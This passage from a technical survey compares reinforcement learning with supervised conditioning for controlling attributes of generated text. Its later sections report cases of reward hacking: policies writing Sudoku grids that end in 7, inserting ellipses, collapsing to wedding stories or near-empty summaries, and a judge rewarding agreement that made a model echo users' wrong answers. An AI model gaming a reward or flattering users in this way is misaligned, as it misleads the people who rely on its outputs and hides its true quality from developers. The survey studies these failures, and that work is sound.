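The penalty discourages text that is unusual for the reference model. If the policy gives a text 20 times the probability that the reference model gives it, the logarithm of the ratio is about 3, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.3. The reward for a text of exactly 100 words would then fall from 1 to 0.7. That is less than the 0.9 for a 90-word text that has the same probability under both models and so receives no penalty.

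Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them similar to the reward model's training texts. Because their reward covers only style, the penalty also has to keep the text coherent and on topic. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO, as defined in *DeepSeekMath*, puts it in the loss, where it doesn't affect the advantages.

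The right strength for the penalty, β, is found by trial and error. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write like Mark Twain and tried five values of β. A β of 0.0005 gave slightly higher rewards than no penalty. Values of 0.002 and above gave little improvement, and training often deteriorated midway. However, they chose β largely by the reward, and a weak penalty would also score well if the policy had learned to raise the judge's score without writing better.

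### Positive sentiment from 5,000 human choices

In their main experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used human judgements rather than a ready-made classifier. They started from a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned on books. The model received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and generated the next 24. Paid labellers compared four continuations of each excerpt and picked the most positive and happy one.

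A reward model learned from about 5,000 such choices to give the chosen continuation the highest score of the four. The policy then trained with PPO on two million of its own continuations, which the reward model scored because paying people to judge them all would have been infeasible. The program adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence, the average of the log ratio in the penalty, at 10 nats. A typical continuation was therefore about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, an average factor of about 1.5 for each of its 24 tokens.

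Ziegler and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,024 new excerpts, with three labellers voting on each. The labellers preferred it to the original model in 88% of cases. In one scene at a police station, the officer asks "can I help you?" in the original model's version and smiles, "obviously pleased to see them", in the trained model's. Training on 20,000 human choices instead of 5,000 made no clear difference, as labellers' preferences between the two versions split 52 to 48.

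The model trained on human choices also beat, in 77% of cases, a model trained on the output of a sentiment classifier for Amazon reviews. This fits Ashok and Póczos's warning about using classifiers outside their own kind of text, since a measure of satisfaction with a product may not capture happiness in a story. But the comparison favours the winner, because the judges came from the same pool and had the same instructions as the people whose choices had trained it. The judges also agreed on the best of four continuations only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%. The experiment shows that a small amount of noisy human judgement can shift a model's tone a long way. It included no model trained on sentiment labels, so it doesn't show whether supervised conditioning would have done as well.

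A programming error during the project reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote natural language, but it learned to produce sexually explicit text from any starting point, because the labellers had instructions to rate such text very low.

### From human preferences to rules

According to Zhang, developers in 2022 and 2023 mostly trained reward models on human preferences and used PPO. They then found that they could train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, without a reward model. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, learned mathematics through GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Word counts and keywords suit this approach well because a short program can check them.

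Some recent work also drops the KL penalty, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematical problems using a rule-based checker. An exact checker removes one of the reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty, since its results stay valid however strange the text becomes. Attribute control still needs a way to keep the text coherent, because any hundred words will meet a hundred-word target, whereas a correct answer to a hard problem usually requires sensible working.

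When no rule can score an attribute, researchers still use learned rewards, with both GRPO and PPO. Liu and colleagues used GRPO with a learned judge of style, and *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) uses PPO to control how strong the sentiment is. As Pang and colleagues argue, which algorithm to use is a separate question from whether a high reward means the text is good.

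### A fixed target or a requested one

Ziegler and colleagues' model writes happy continuations, and a user who wants sad ones has to train another model. The target sentiment was the same throughout training, so the model encoded it in its parameters and did not learn to take it from the prompt.

Liu and colleagues made four models in this way, one each for Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy. The style judge supplied 60% of the reward, and the rest came from a score for story quality and a check on length and ending. On the judge's scale from 0 to 1, the four models averaged 0.893, while GPT-oss-120B, a model about fifteen times as large, averaged 0.516 with prompting alone. The four models had been trained against this same judge. The prompts named the author, but each model was trained with only one name, so it had no training signal linking a change of name to a change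 of style.

To make a policy steerable, the developer draws a new target a for each training prompt, writes it into the prompt and rewards the text for matching it. Leaving out the penalty, the objective becomes

J(θ) = E[ R(y, a) ], with y drawn from π(y | x, a)

A 100-word text earns a reward of 1.0 if the prompt asked for 100 words and 0.5 if it asked for 200. The policy can score well across all requests only by using the number in the prompt, which serves the same purpose as the control code in supervised conditioning. Unlike a label measured from existing text, a request can take any value, including combinations of attributes that no existing text has, provided the policy sometimes gets close enough to earn a useful reward. GRPO suits this set-up well because it compares texts written for the same request, so texts for an easy target are never compared with texts for a hard one.

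Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, applied the idea to reasoning length. They added "Think for N tokens" to math problems, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below N. A correct answer that missed by 1,000 tokens still earned 0.7, so accuracy counted for more than length.

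After 700 training steps, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length on mathematical problems. On kinds of questions not included in the training, the gap was 20% to 40%. These figures somewhat understate the errors, because Aggarwal and Welleck averaged the lengths before comparing them with the target, so answers that were too long could cancel out answers that were too short. Still, a user could now get a wide range of lengths from one model by changing a number. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger reasoning model with the same reward, but on five token budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 instead of a continuous range.

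The same change works for sentiment. Hugging Face's *GPT2-IMDB-ctrl* is a small model that writes film reviews, trained by PPO with "[negative]", "[neutral]" or "[positive]" at the start of each prompt. *Sentiment- and Keyword-Controllable Text Generation in German with Pre-trained Language Models* (Żal, Lu and Gu, 2024) uses two such markers. After a German GPT-2 was trained on labelled reviews, 84% of its texts had the requested sentiment. Further training with PPO, with the marker chosen at random and the classifier's logit for the requested sentiment as the reward, raised the figure to 99%. The same classifier supplied the reward and graded the texts, and the test had only 100 of them, so the result shows that the policy learned to follow the marker but is weaker evidence of how readers would judge the sentiment.

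## Do the two approaches aim at the same result?

The two approaches aim at the same result when reinforcement learning uses one particular reward and penalty strength. Its best possible policy is then p(y | x, a), the distribution that supervised conditioning also tries to learn. Developers rarely use those settings, and the usual ones favour a policy that scores higher but produces less varied text.

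### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt x, the KL-penalised objective given earlier is

J = E[ R(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ]

Given the reference model ρ, the policy π that best balances reward and penalty is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp( R(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each text's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

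The proof takes two lines. R is the same as β log exp(R / β), so the whole objective fits under one logarithm, and the definition of π* then separates out Z:

J = −β E[ log( π(y | x) / (ρ(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β)) ) ]

J = β log Z(x) − β E[ log( π(y | x) / π*(y | x) ) ]

The policy cannot affect the first term. The average in the second term is the KL divergence between the policy and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π*. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, gives this proof and notes that Ziegler and colleagues had mentioned the formula without deriving it. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the result was already known in research that treats control as inference.

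### The same answer from Bayes' rule

Now suppose that a classifier gives p(a | x, y), the probability that text y has attribute a. Take the logarithm of that probability as the reward and set β to 1. The exponential cancels the logarithm, which leaves

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × p(a | x, y) / p(a | x)

This is Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the classifier as the evidence, so π* is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they have the attribute. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive this result with inoffensiveness as the attribute. They argue that the KL penalty, more than the reward maximisation, explains why the method works.

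Supervised conditioning can reach the same distribution without a reward. The reference model generates a large number of texts, the classifier labels each one a with probability p(a | x, y), and a model is trained on the labelled texts. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequency of each text among those labelled a, which is p(y | x, a).

Suppose the reference model can write only three texts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being positive. Multiplying each text's two probabilities gives 0.05, 0.15 and 0.18, which add up to 0.38. Dividing each product by 0.38 gives the second row of the table, where β = 1. For other values of β, the classifier's probabilities are first raised to the power 1/β.

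| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Average probability of "positive" | Chance that two samples are the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 38% |
| Conditioning, or β = 1 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 40% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 54% |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.90 | 99% |

A β of 0.5 has the same effect as conditioning on two independent judges both calling the text positive, and a β of 0.1 is equivalent to using ten judges. Conditioning raises average positivity a lot and barely reduces variety. Lowering β to 0.1 raises positivity further, but a user who asks for ten drafts will probably get ten copies of the third text. A small β also magnifies the classifier's mistakes, which makes reward gaming more likely.

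Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text or texts with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, because the plain objective does not reward variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) likewise finds that output diversity keeps falling during training without the penalty. The penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy, and it can limit the improvement of a model that starts out weak.

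### What the equivalence depends on

Small changes to the set-up lead to quite different targets, even with the same three texts and the same classifier:

| Change | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| The reward is the probability p, not its logarithm | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| The reward is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| The supervised training texts occur with frequencies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
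| The classifier labels every text with p of at least 0.5 as positive | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The second and third rows change the reward but keep β at 1. The value of β means little on its own because its effect depends on the scale of the reward. At the β of 0.0005 that Liu and colleagues chose for their Mark Twain model, the target π* is far from conditioning, since a difference of 0.01 in reward changes a text's relative probability by a factor of about 485 million.

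Training usually stops long before the policy reaches such a target. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a certain distance. The formula for π* therefore shows the direction of training better than its end point.

The fourth row concerns the prior. Supervised conditioning normally uses texts by people, such as film reviews or a shop's old product descriptions, so the model learns how those writers express a positive opinion. Reinforcement learning starts from what the reference model already writes. If the reference model gives a text zero probability, so does π*. Human texts can teach a model things it would not have produced by itself, which is an advantage if the developer wants the model to write like the data.

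The last row shows the effect of simplifying the labels. A classifier that outputs only "positive" or "negative" discards the difference between 0.5 and 0.9, so the mildly positive text ends up more probable than the very positive one. Finer labels, such as SteerLM's ratings from 0 to 9, lose less information.

An inaccurate classifier does not break the equivalence. Both methods then aim at the same wrong distribution.

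Word counts and keywords behave differently from sentiment. An extractor gives a reward of 1 for a text that meets the request and 0 for any other. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that if the reference model succeeds with probability s, the best policy succeeds with probability

s × exp(1 / β) / (1 − s + s × exp(1 / β))

A model that starts at 10% success needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90%, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. As β falls towards zero, π* approaches the reference model conditioned on success. If the target is 100 words, for example, texts of that length keep their probabilities relative to one another, and the probability of all other texts falls towards zero. A very small β is therefore harmless in theory when an extractor provides the reward, but it destroys variety when a classifier provides graded scores.

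If β is exactly zero, a policy that writes the same 100-word text every time earns as much reward as one that writes a thousand different ones, so the objective does not favour variety.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

So far the model could represent any distribution. A real model has limited capacity and can only approximate the target, and the two methods measure the quality of the approximation differently. If p is the target, the two measures are

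forward KL = E[ log( p(y) / π(y) ) ], averaged over texts from the target

reverse KL = E[ log( π(y) / p(y) ) ], averaged over texts from the policy

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the supervised loss equals the forward KL plus a constant, and that maximising the penalised reward minimises the reverse KL to π*. Both KLs are zero when the model matches the target exactly, so the difference between them matters only when the model cannot match it.

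Suppose the target gives a text a probability of 0.4 and the model gives it 0.001. That text adds about 2.4 to the forward KL and almost nothing to the reverse KL, because the model hardly ever writes it. Swapping the two probabilities swaps these contributions. Supervised training therefore penalizes a model for leaving out texts that belong to the target, and a model too limited to match the target spreads its probability too widely. Reinforcement learning penalizes a model for writing texts that don't belong, so a limited model concentrates its probability on a few texts that do.

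Dymetman built an example small enough to calculate exactly. A text is a string of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and it is valid if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible strings are valid. The policy generates each symbol based only on the previous one, so it has no access to the first symbol when it generates the last. The reference model, which doesn't have this restriction, generates valid strings about 35% of the time.

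With β at 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which a model can write by copying the previous symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman presents this as a failure of reinforcement learning, and it is a failure to produce varied strings. But for someone who needs an exact word count, the policy with the lowest forward KL failed worse, because it wrote valid strings only about 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference model.

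A modern language model is far less restricted than this one, but Dymetman notes that probably no ordinary language model can exactly match the conditional distribution for even a simple requirement, such as the presence of a certain word. To match it, the model would have to adjust every token's probability by the chance that the word will still appear later.

Reinforcement learning uses the reverse KL largely for convenience. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that the reverse KL needs only samples from the policy, while minimising the forward KL directly is intractable in reinforcement learning. Supervised conditioning can minimise the forward KL because the texts labelled "positive" are already samples from its target.

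The direction of the KL divergence also does not depend on whether learning is on-policy. Korbak describes distributional policy gradients, a method that trains on texts sampled from the policy and weights each one by its target probability divided by its probability under the policy. This minimises the forward KL, and Korbak considers the results comparable to those of KL-penalised reinforcement learning.

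Another option is to keep the reward but reverse the direction of the penalty, so that it penalizes the policy for dropping texts that the reference model would write. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found in its experiments that the reversed penalty led to several styles of solution, whereas the usual one led to a single style.

### Asking for a good score instead of the best one

Conditioning is arguably preferable when variety matters, for example when a writer wants several drafts to choose from. It trains a model to reproduce the whole range of texts that received each rating, whereas reinforcement learning with a weak penalty removes any variation that lowers the score.

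Users can also ask such a model for a score that is high but ordinary, such as an 8 on a scale where people rate texts from 1 to 10. Competent writers often get an 8, and the model imitates the texts that typically earn it. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model toward whatever the raters score highest, which may be text that exploits their biases, such as a fondness for long or flattering answers.

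This argument has two caveats. First, conditioning tends to perform worse, because learning the full distribution of texts at every rating is harder than learning to write one kind of high-scoring text. Second, conditioning still exploits the raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score becomes more extreme. A text may be rated 10 because it is good or because the rater was fooled, so a model that imitates such texts will learn both to write well and to fool raters.

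As derived above, reinforcement learning with a log-probability reward and β = 1 keeps exactly as much variety as conditioning, so the objection about lost variety applies to weak penalties and not to the method itself. Reinforcement learning can also aim for a moderate target if the developer rewards closeness to 8 instead of a high score. The remaining difference is that conditioning keeps variety by default, unless the user requests something extreme, while reinforcement learning loses it unless the developer sets the reward and penalty carefully.

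### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

The target distribution covers only the prompts used in training. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the new task, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Several recent studies have compared forgetting under the two methods, though on general tasks rather than on training with attribute labels.

In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. They varied the settings and used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty, then tested the models on unrelated benchmarks. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on those benchmarks hardly changed. The supervised models reached similar performance on the new task, but their benchmark scores fell much more.

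Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict the forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, a network was shown a digit and could answer with any digit that was also even or also odd. Supervised training on arbitrarily chosen correct labels caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning, but supervised training on the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions caused the least.

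That result connects with the Bayesian picture. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that if a model writes texts and a checker discards the failures, the remaining texts follow the distribution closest to the model among all those that contain only successful texts. That distribution is again the reference model conditioned on success. Supervised training on a model's own successful texts should therefore make it forget very little.

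Chen and colleagues tried this, and it did not work that well. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on the models' own correct answers, on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, or with GRPO. Training on a model's own answers still caused clearly more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. These are the figures for the larger model's answers and GRPO, in percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B:

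| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, supervised training matched the accuracy it had reached with the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data protects a model's other abilities.

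Chen and colleagues use a simplified model with bell curves to show how this could happen even though reverse KL tolerates dropping parts of a target. If the policy is a single curve, it has to move away from its old knowledge to learn something new, and training with reverse KL then causes slightly more forgetting than training with forward KL. If the policy is made of two curves, training with reverse KL moves one and leaves the other in place, while training with forward KL takes probability away from the old curve to cover the new target. The two-curve case is probably closer to a language model, but it is still an illustration.

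Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, dispute that on-policy data is necessary. They repeated the general-knowledge test on Llama 3.1 8B, where supervised training had looked worst, with a different batch size and learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Supervised training then matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss on other tasks. On a tool-use task with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, gentler settings scored 1 point lower on the new task but 9 points higher on the others. Developers who choose settings only by performance on the new task would miss these better settings.

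This considerably weakens the case against supervised training, but on-policy methods keep some of their advantage. Joshi and colleagues mainly compared supervised training with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that has seen the correct answer guides the model's own attempts. With careful tuning, the two were about equal on science questions and tool use. Self-distillation gained 26.7 points on bar-exam questions and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while supervised training gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Shenfeld and colleagues had also varied their settings and still found a gap between supervised training and GRPO, so tuning may not explain everything.

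The cause of forgetting is also unsettled. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence from the original model did not always predict forgetting, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar view after examining a model's internal circuits. In that study, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its original circuits but learned the new task more slowly.

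The source of the training texts also seems to matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model. Forgetting affected a much broader range of tasks in the Gemma model. On one set of hard science questions, the smaller Qwen model even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning. For attribute control, this suggests that labelled texts close to what the model already writes are safer, and that a developer who trains on unfamiliar human texts has more reason to keep the learning rate low.

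## How does an attribute classifier fail when it is used as a reward?

A classifier can be right about nearly every text in its test set and still be an unsafe reward. The test set resembles the texts the classifier learned from, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the texts the classifier has to score. The policy gets extra reward for texts that the classifier scores too high, so training makes it produce more of them. Pang and colleagues call this reward gaming, and other researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation.

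### One flawed text in a thousand

Suppose half of a model's texts count as positive. A classifier scores ordinary positive texts 0.9 and negative ones 0. One text in a thousand has a flaw, such as a meaningless run of exclamation marks, and the classifier scores it 1.0. If the classifier makes no other mistakes, it is 99.9% accurate, and a test set of a thousand texts will contain about one example of the flaw.

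The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each text's starting probability by exp(reward / β). With β = 0.01, the factor is e⁹⁰ for ordinary positive texts, which start with 49.9% of the probability, and e¹⁰⁰ for flawed ones, which start with 0.1%. The ratio of flawed to ordinary positive texts becomes

(0.001 × e¹⁰⁰) / (0.499 × e⁹⁰) ≈ 0.002 × e¹⁰ ≈ 44

About 98% of the policy's output (44/45) therefore exploits the flaw. Its average reward is 0.998, so a developer who watches only the reward sees a nearly perfect training run.

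Supervised conditioning can use the same classifier with much less damage. Flawed texts make up 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.2%, of the texts labelled "positive", so a model that imitates those texts will write the flaw 0.2% of the time. The label discards the difference between scores of 0.9 and 1.0, which reinforcement learning amplifies. But if the developer labelled texts with their exact scores and a user requested 1.0, only flawed texts would match, so a well-trained model would produce only flawed texts.

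A stronger KL penalty also helps, up to a point. Texts that exploit the flaw make up 0.5% of the output at β = 0.1, 23% at 0.02 and 98% at 0.01. They become more common than ordinary positive texts when β falls below the gap in score divided by the logarithm of the ratio of starting probabilities, which here is 0.1 / log 499, or about 0.016. A developer who doesn't know about the flaw can't calculate this threshold.

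The KL penalty is also the same for a rare bad text as for an equally rare good one. If one in 1,000 of the reference model's texts is flawed, a policy that writes only flawed texts can have a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the reference model. That is within the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed their sentiment model.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three texts, where the reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious score. The worst text earns the highest reward but starts with a probability of only 2%. The reward ranks the two common texts correctly, so it looks informative until training begins.

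### Sudoku grids that end in 7

Pang and colleagues produced this failure on purpose in a Sudoku task. The policy receives the first 36 to 80 cells of a completed grid, read row by row, and has to write the rest. The reward comes from a trained classifier, as it would for sentiment, but a program can check every answer. The researchers could therefore plant a specific fault in the classifier's training data and compare the reward with whether the grid was actually valid.

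In one experiment, the classifier failed because some of its training data was mislabelled. It was trained on 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid, but 500 of the "valid" grids, or 0.05% of all the data, were actually invalid. Those 500 all ended in 7, and no other grid did. This simulates annotators who consistently misjudge one rare kind of text. The classifier was 99.3% accurate on its test set, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.

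Soon after reinforcement learning began, most of the policy's grids ended in 7, and the share settled at around 85%. Only 0.1% of the correct answers end that way. The reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% of the grids were valid, but the true share stayed below 15%. A model trained by supervised learning on the 500,000 "valid" grids completed 74.7% of grids correctly. The mislabelled grids were also in its training data, but made up only one in a thousand examples.

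The gap between 15% and 74.7% does not measure the advantage of supervised conditioning, because the supervised model received no attribute labels and only imitated the grids marked valid. Both generators were also tiny, with two encoder and two decoder layers. Pang and colleagues chose β to give the highest validation reward, which favours gaming when the reward is faulty. They set out to show that gaming can happen, and leave open how easily it happens in practice.

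A policy can also game the reward when every label is correct. Another dataset had 200,000 valid and 200,000 invalid grids, all correctly labelled, but 99.9% of the invalid ones had a repeated number in the last row. A classifier could do very well by checking only that row, and the one trained on this data reached 99.9% accuracy. During the first 1,500 training steps, most of the policy's grids had no repeats in the last row. These grids earned an average reward of more than 0.98, but 92.8% of them were invalid.

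The remaining cause is a gap in the training data, which Pang and colleagues call covariate shift. They trained a classifier only on grids ending in 1. It wrongly accepted 1 in 1,000 invalid grids with that ending, but 659 in 1,000 with other endings. Its test accuracy of 96.5% did not reflect the errors on other endings, because the test grids also all ended in 1. Under reinforcement learning, the reward again passed 0.8, while fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid.

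### The same faults in translations and summaries

Real text has similar coincidences. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier on experts' error markings and used it to reward each token in Chinese-to-English translation. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of errors, presumably because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. During reinforcement learning, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters.

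In another run the policy overused "conduct", a word that made up 0.01% of the classifier's training tokens. A sentence about countries reporting evidence of Zika transmission became one about countries that were "able to conduct the evidence". Banning a word might not help much. Pang and colleagues suspect that the policy would then find other patterns that are harder to spot.

Even with a KL penalty (β = 0.1), translations from these runs never scored above 21.0 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The supervised model scored 23.1.

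Gaps in the training data also caused failures. One policy was trained to summarise several articles at once, and a classifier rewarded it for including only claims that the articles supported. None of the summaries used to train the classifier was shorter than seven tokens. After the policy was trained, more than 90% of its summaries had at most two tokens. The classifier may have been right to score these highly, since a nearly empty summary contains nothing false, but it was useless as the only reward.

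In German-to-English translation, the reward was BLEURT, a quality measure learned from expert ratings. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 63.9 to 65.5, but translations of long passages became more and more repetitive. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in BLEURT's training data were highly repetitive. For long passages, highly repetitive translations had an average BLEURT score of 42.7, compared with 42.3 for ordinary ones.

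A large β did not remove the repetition. Supervised language models often assign high probability to repetitive text, so a penalty for departing from such a model does little to prevent repetition.

### Every story leads to a wedding

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online essay from 2022, retells a well-known anecdote from Paul Christiano, one of Ziegler's co-authors, about a model gaming a sentiment reward. Researchers at OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever opening they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

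The reward model was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events, so a wedding was the highest-scoring continuation of any story. Its classification was correct, unlike the Sudoku classifier's, because a wedding party is a happy scene. A more accurate classifier might therefore not have kept the stories varied.

The account is second-hand and gives no training settings or counts. The researchers tried only openings from fiction, and as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate further. The samples published by Ziegler and colleagues may show a milder version of the same effect. Someone smiles in all three continuations of their police-station scene, though three samples are too few to establish a pattern.

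### True quality rises, then falls

To measure how much optimisation a reward model can withstand, researchers need to know the true quality of the text throughout training. Human ratings would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true quality. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of texts, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then used the smaller models as the reward.

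As training continued, the smaller model's score kept climbing, while the true score rose, levelled off and fell. For PPO without a KL penalty, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

true reward = d × (c − k × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, c and k are fitted constants, and the starting policy has a reward of 0. The true reward peaks at d = exp(c / k − 1) and returns to 0 when d is e times that value. By this formula, a policy has lost all its gain in true reward when its KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak.

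Gao and colleagues offer two reasons why the true score falls behind. The first is that a text can score highly because it is good or because the reward model made a random error in its favour, and selecting for high scores selects for both. If the errors are well behaved, this slows the rise in true quality but doesn't reverse it. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, which is that some texts are unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping.

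Larger reward models had a smaller k, so the true reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Policy size mattered little, as the true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. However, Pang and colleagues cite experiments with games and traffic control in which more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more, so a larger policy may still be more likely to exploit flaws in its reward.

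The curve suggests stopping training at the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty gave no benefit beyond stopping early. Policies at the same distance from the initial policy had the same true reward with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The reward keeps rising after quality peaks, so a developer needs another measure to find the peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes methods that monitor training for warning signs and halt it before quality collapses. But early stopping works only if quality improves first, and two of Pang and colleagues' runs would have been better not started. In their first Sudoku experiment, validity was below 15% throughout, and their translator, which tended to produce ellipses, never matched the supervised model.

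Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, and used GPT-4 to judge the results. The same formula fitted the win rates well. Correcting for text length did not remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

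Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Once the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy exceeds roughly log M nats, where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, moving further away brings no more benefit and risks a decline.

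The researchers tested the rule by treating a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the true reward and training much smaller reward models on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest of these models, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the rule holds, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the peak gain by only about 41%.

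The rule also gives a rough stopping point that doesn't require measuring true quality. For 5,000 comparisons, log M is 8.5 nats, close to the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for sentiment. This may be a coincidence, because the theory does not fix the constants. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted texts from an unchanged model instead of training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, so a budget derived from selection may be too tight for PPO.

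### Would several classifiers be safer?

An ensemble combines the scores of several classifiers, for example by averaging them. If one classifier gives the flawed text from the worked example 1.0 and two others give it 0.2, the average is 0.47. That is well below the 0.9 for an ordinary positive text, so the flawed text no longer gets the higher reward. If all three classifiers give it 1.0, it still does.

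Ensembles therefore help against errors that differ between classifiers. They would do little in Pang and colleagues' first Sudoku experiment, because every classifier trained on that data would probably learn that a final 7 means "valid". Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues report in the title of a 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

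Using a large language model to judge outputs against written criteria doesn't avoid the problem either. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments in which policies met the criteria as written while overall quality fell, and others in which they exploited the judge's biases. It proposes repairing defects in the criteria before training starts. Another method randomly drops some of the criteria at each step, so that the policy doesn't train against a fixed list.

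### Retraining the classifier on the right texts

The most direct remedy is to have people label new texts and correct the classifier, but how well this works depends heavily on where the texts come from. In the worked example, a developer would have to label about 3,000 texts from the starting model to have a 95% chance of seeing the flaw at least once, whereas almost any text from the trained policy would reveal it.

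Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, tested this with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, and it initially chose the user's 3.1% of the time. Training it with rewards from a judge that favoured agreement with the user raised this error rate to 37.7%.

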